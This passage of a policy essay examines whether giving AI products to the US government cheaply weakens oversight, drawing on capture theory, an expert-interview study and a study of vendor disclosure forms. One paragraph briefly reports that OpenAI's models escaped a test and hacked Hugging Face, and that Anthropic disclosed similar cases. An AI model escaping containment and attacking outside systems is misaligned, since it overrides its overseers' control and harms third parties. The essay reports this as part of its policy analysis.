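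Fear of losing access seems to be the strongest of these pressures. Anthropic limited Mythos to a small group of trusted partners when it announced the model in April. Mythos could find thousands of unknown security flaws in common software, so agencies badly wanted it. CISA still had no access weeks later, according to the think tank IFP. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access to its models.

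An agency in CISA's position has good reason not to annoy the developer, because it fears losing access to the model's capabilities. It would have the same reason if it paid full price. The most convincing explanation of how supplying a model could weaken oversight therefore depends least on the model being free.

### What counts as proof of capture

Carpenter and Moss, whose strict definition of capture requires intent, also set a demanding test for anyone who alleges it. The critic has to provide three things:

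- An account of the public interest that others could challenge with evidence.
- Proof that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- Proof that the industry acted to bring this about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of the change.

The test stops people from calling every rule they dislike a product of capture. It also covers cases where an industry wants fewer rules, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture. Older theories focused on industries that used regulation to keep out competitors. Both kinds of capture are possible in AI, but critics of free supply mainly fear the corrosive kind.

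The most relevant study of how capture might happen in American AI policy came out before the dollar deals. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, reviewed theories of capture and interviewed 17 AI policy experts. The experts worried mostly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others. They most often named these channels of influence:

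| Channel | What it involves | Experts who named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems officials work on | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research and researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Shaping what officials get to know | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Gaining deference through prestige | 7 |
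| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

Giving products to the government is not on this list, but it could strengthen some of the channels that are, since a company whose engineers work with an agency shapes much of what that agency knows about AI. The study is useful as a list of channels to check, but its numbers only show how many of the 17 experts raised each one, not how well it works, and a different 17 might have produced a different order. Its recommendations include building technical expertise in government, and the $10 million the United States has given CAISI does little to achieve that.

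### Applying the test to the federal government

The first difficulty is defining the public interest. Carpenter suggests looking at statutes, but Congress has passed none that specifies how much testing a frontier model needs. A critic could argue that the public wants mandatory tests and published results, and a defender could answer that delay would help China or hold back useful products. OpenAI unintentionally strengthened the critic's case when it asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, because it is difficult to call the present level of testing adequate if one of the companies being tested thinks it is too low.

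Evidence that policy moved towards industry is easier to find. Tom's Hardware reports that an early draft of the June order would have made review before release compulsory, and that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the plan. A later version asked for voluntary review up to 90 days before release. After a postponement in May, Trump signed an order that reduced the period to 30 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling this "the AI industry's latest victory". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the result, according to Fortune (2026).

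Over a longer period, though, policy moved toward more oversight. Trump cancelled President Biden's AI order on his first day in office in January 2025, and Axios describes his first year as a systematic dismantling of Biden's safety work. GSA signed its first dollar deals that August. By the following summer, with agencies using the cheap products, the administration had moved from almost no oversight to voluntary testing and then to the accord. The federal government was most permissive before the companies gave it anything, so the timing does not fit the theory that the gifts caused the permissiveness.

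The case against free supply fails on the last part of the test. There is fair evidence that companies influenced the June order, but no public evidence that any of them used a cheap licence to do it. The companies also had an ordinary commercial reason to offer the licences, since they wanted paying customers later.

Oversight can be weak even when a case fails this test, because the test requires that the industry meant to weaken the rules, and dependence can weaken enforcement without anyone intending it. If an official quietly drops a difficult question because her department needs the product, she has not been captured in Carpenter and Moss's sense, but the public is no safer than if she had been.

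### The discounts and the hacking incidents

The timing of the second round of deals could lead a suspicious reader to conclude that the government had let its suppliers off in return for cheap software. GSA announced half-price ChatGPT on 10 September 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic then signed an accord with no penalties. On 27 October, GSA announced Anthropic's discount, after Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its own.

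A more ordinary explanation is that the old prices were expiring and agencies needed new ones. The incidents happened while companies were testing models, and they don't show that ChatGPT had exposed any agency's files. Still, GSA missed an opportunity to limit the deals to companies that agreed to publish an outside audit. The terms it publicised were mainly about price and government data.

Generosity does not appear to have earned suppliers better treatment, which is some evidence against gifts as the explanation for the light rules. Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for a dollar, and the administration excluded it within seven months. Nvidia offered no one-dollar chatbot and signed the same accord as everyone else. This comparison is limited because, as with SB 53, light rules help every developer.

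Ideology explains more of the administration's reluctance to regulate than free supply does. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, and he continues to oppose federal legislation. IAPP, citing Politico, describes three camps among his officials in the argument over the June order. Sacks favoured innovation, while Bessent and Wiles wanted the voluntary first look at new models that Trump eventually chose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pressed for tighter restrictions because foreign adversaries might turn the models into weapons. His department had used Claude longer and more deeply than most, so dependence on a supplier had not made him reluctant to regulate it, though it may have helped that he was already trying to replace that supplier.

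Competition with China, like ideology, discourages strict oversight. CAISSI's duties include measuring American models against those of adversaries and securing American "dominance" of international standards. Even Amodei, the leading advocate of slower development, talked after the White House meeting about the need to "win safely". A government that thinks it is in a race will hesitate to slow its own companies, whether or not they give it free chatbots.

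Lobbying best explains particular changes, such as the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. Companies knew what was in the draft and had a clear interest in a shorter review. Together, these three explanations account for most of what happened, and free supply adds little. It is more likely to affect oversight later and at lower levels of government, when an official has to decide whether to suspend a product that her own colleagues use.

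### What a large customer learns

Some people would argue the opposite, that buying AI makes a government a better overseer because its staff see how the models fail and its lawyers learn what the companies will and won't accept in a contract. One analyst told Axios that AI companies have economic incentives to "trumpet their capabilities", which is a reason for the government to be able to evaluate models itself. Officials who use the models every day should be less easily impressed by the companies' claims.

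An agency that uses a chatbot every day learns only some of what an overseer needs to know. It will notice that the chatbot invents court cases, but it won't discover whether the model could help somebody make a nerve agent, because the agency has the version with safeguards and no reason to ask. It mostly has to rely on the supplier for information about training methods, safety tests and known weaknesses.

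*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much vendors disclose when a public buyer asks. It studied the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions about how a system works, what data trained it and how well it performs. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, created the form, and more than 300 public bodies use it. Vendors fill it in themselves, and the coalition mainly checks that they have answered every question, not that the answers are true.

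The researchers collected 39 completed forms for systems sold to local governments. Two researchers scored each form separately from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure), using criteria from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, then settled their disagreements. The team also spent about 20 hours interviewing nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

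Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting full marks. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest mark. One vendor wrote only that its data was "collected with proprietary methods". Another ten named the type of data, such as public government web pages, but rarely said how they had obtained it or whom it represented.

Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. No vendor reported a result on a publicly available dataset, so cities could not repeat the tests or compare products fairly.

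A single high accuracy figure can mislead. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Suppose a chatbot for housing benefit gets 90% on a test of 900 simple questions and 100 hard ones. It might have answered 882 of the simple questions correctly and only 18 of the hard ones. An office where half the questions are hard would then get correct answers 58% of the time. The office would need to know what was in the test to predict this.

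The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes many completed forms in a searchable registry, and vendors treat them partly as advertising. Vendors also worry about legal risk and about telling competitors too much. Some buyers don't ask for more information. A finance specialist in a small city told the researchers, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know whether the product solved the problem.

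Kuehnert and colleagues see some value in the form. A vague answer can start a useful conversation, and one privacy official described a vendor that answered more openly because it trusted the city. They recommend using the form as a first step, followed by direct questions, testing or an outside evaluation.

Most of the vendors interviewed for the study worked for small companies, so the results don't apply directly to OpenAI or Google. Frontier developers publish long reports on their models, and SB 53 now requires some of this reporting. But the study does show that asking vendors for information is not enough. Hundreds of public bodies wanted this information and had contracts to offer, yet most vendors in the sample left out the details a careful buyer would need. A company that supplies its product for a dollar has even less reason to provide them.

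### What a large customer demands

Buying power may matter more than knowledge. A government that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a company's models can ask for things it would not get through a voluntary agreement. GSA has already used its position to propose rules on data and portability.

The Defense Department used its position differently, demanding that Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. A government that both buys AI products and regulates their safety may end up using its buying power to get products that do what it asks, even when a safety regulator would want them to refuse. Warner raised this concern in June, saying he would watch for signs that the administration was using the new testing partnerships to pressure companies into changing their products or terms for partisan purposes (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

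GSA could use the same power for oversight. A contract could require the supplier to give CAISI a version of every new frontier model without safeguards 30 days before release, and allow the centre to publish a summary of its findings. Any company that wanted federal customers would then have to accept testing, without a vote in the Senate. The requirement would end if the company decided it would rather lose the contract than accept the tests. GSA missed its best chance to ask for these terms when it signed the current deals with OpenAI and Anthropic.
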